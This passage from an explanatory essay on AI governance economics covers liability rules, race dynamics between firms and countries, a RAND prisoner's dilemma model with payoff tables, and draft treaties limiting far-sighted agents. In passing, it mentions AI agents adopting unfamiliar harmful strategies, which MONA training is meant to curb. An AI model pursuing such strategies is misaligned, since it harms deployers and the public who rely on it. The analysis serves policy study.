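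Full liability for harm can make firms too cautious, because customers receive some of the benefits. For a monopolist, Choi and colleagues find that the best liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm from an unsafe product and *C* is the benefit to customers from a safe one, as a multiple of the firm's profit. If customers gain twice the firm's profit, the firm should pay a third of the harm. With two firms, liability set this way aligns their joint interests with society's, but doesn't stop them from racing each other. Reducing the first mover's advantage or increasing the variety of the underlying technology would help. Where governments can't do either, Choi and colleagues consider direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act justified.

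Competition doesn't always push developers towards riskier agents, because firms can also wait too long. If tests are poor and the risks are similar, each firm may hope the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. In the model, firms race when the technology is less likely to be unsafe and wait for each other as that likelihood rises. When it rises further, neither would release early even if they acted together.

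Liability also changes the choice between MONA and ordinary training. In the earlier negotiation example, a deployer who bore the whole loss from harmful strategies preferred the MONA agent once more than 1/7 of the unfamiliar strategies were harmful. If the deployer bears only part of the loss, that fraction has to be higher. When a quarter of the unfamiliar strategies are harmful, the deployer prefers the MONA agent only if it bears at least 57% of the loss. Courts could impose liability without measuring any agent's horizon, but only for harms that somebody discovers and traces to the deployer.

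### When countries hold back

A country that restricts far-sighted agents may worry that another will not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing AI that could replace people in most economic and military work. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. A country could also accelerate by allowing far-sighted agents that others have banned.

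The country that succeeds first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, but one that holds back while the other accelerates succeeds first with a probability *x* of less than 1/2. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents the danger of less careful development. Each country does best to accelerate, whatever the other does, if

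(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16. With a cost of 10, the payoffs are:

| | Other holds back | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Accelerate** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is unlikely to last. If the cost is 25 instead, a country that accelerates alone gets 51, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and an agreement can hold without penalties. But a country that expects the other to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, since it gets 35 instead of 19. Raising the cost further doesn't change this, because a country that holds back alone suffers the danger anyway. For an agreement to hold, each government must therefore believe both that the danger is severe and that the other will hold back.

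Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them succeeds. Suppose the cost is still 10 and the chance of a breakthrough is 10% per round. In each round without a breakthrough, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. Permanent restraint is then worth 87 to each country. A country that accelerated permanently while the other kept holding back would get 102. But if the other country responded by accelerating permanently too, breaking the agreement would be worth only about 71, so both should keep to it.

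Retaliation deters less when a breakthrough is near, because the race will probably end before the punishment matters. If the chance of a breakthrough is 70% per round, restraint is worth 61.3 and breaking the agreement is worth 62.7. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain if countries make it early.

Retaliation also requires each country to know what the other is doing. A pricing regulator can examine the prices a foreign company charges local customers wherever its software runs, but enforcing a rule about agents' horizons may require access to training records in another country's laboratories. If one government can secretly lengthen its agents' horizons, the other cannot retaliate until the results appear. False suspicion is also dangerous, because permanent retaliation ends the agreement even if the accused country kept to it.

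*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safety measures exist. The Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls for a similar purpose. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump said at the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the RAND model, another country that believed him would do best to accelerate, even if it considered the danger very high.
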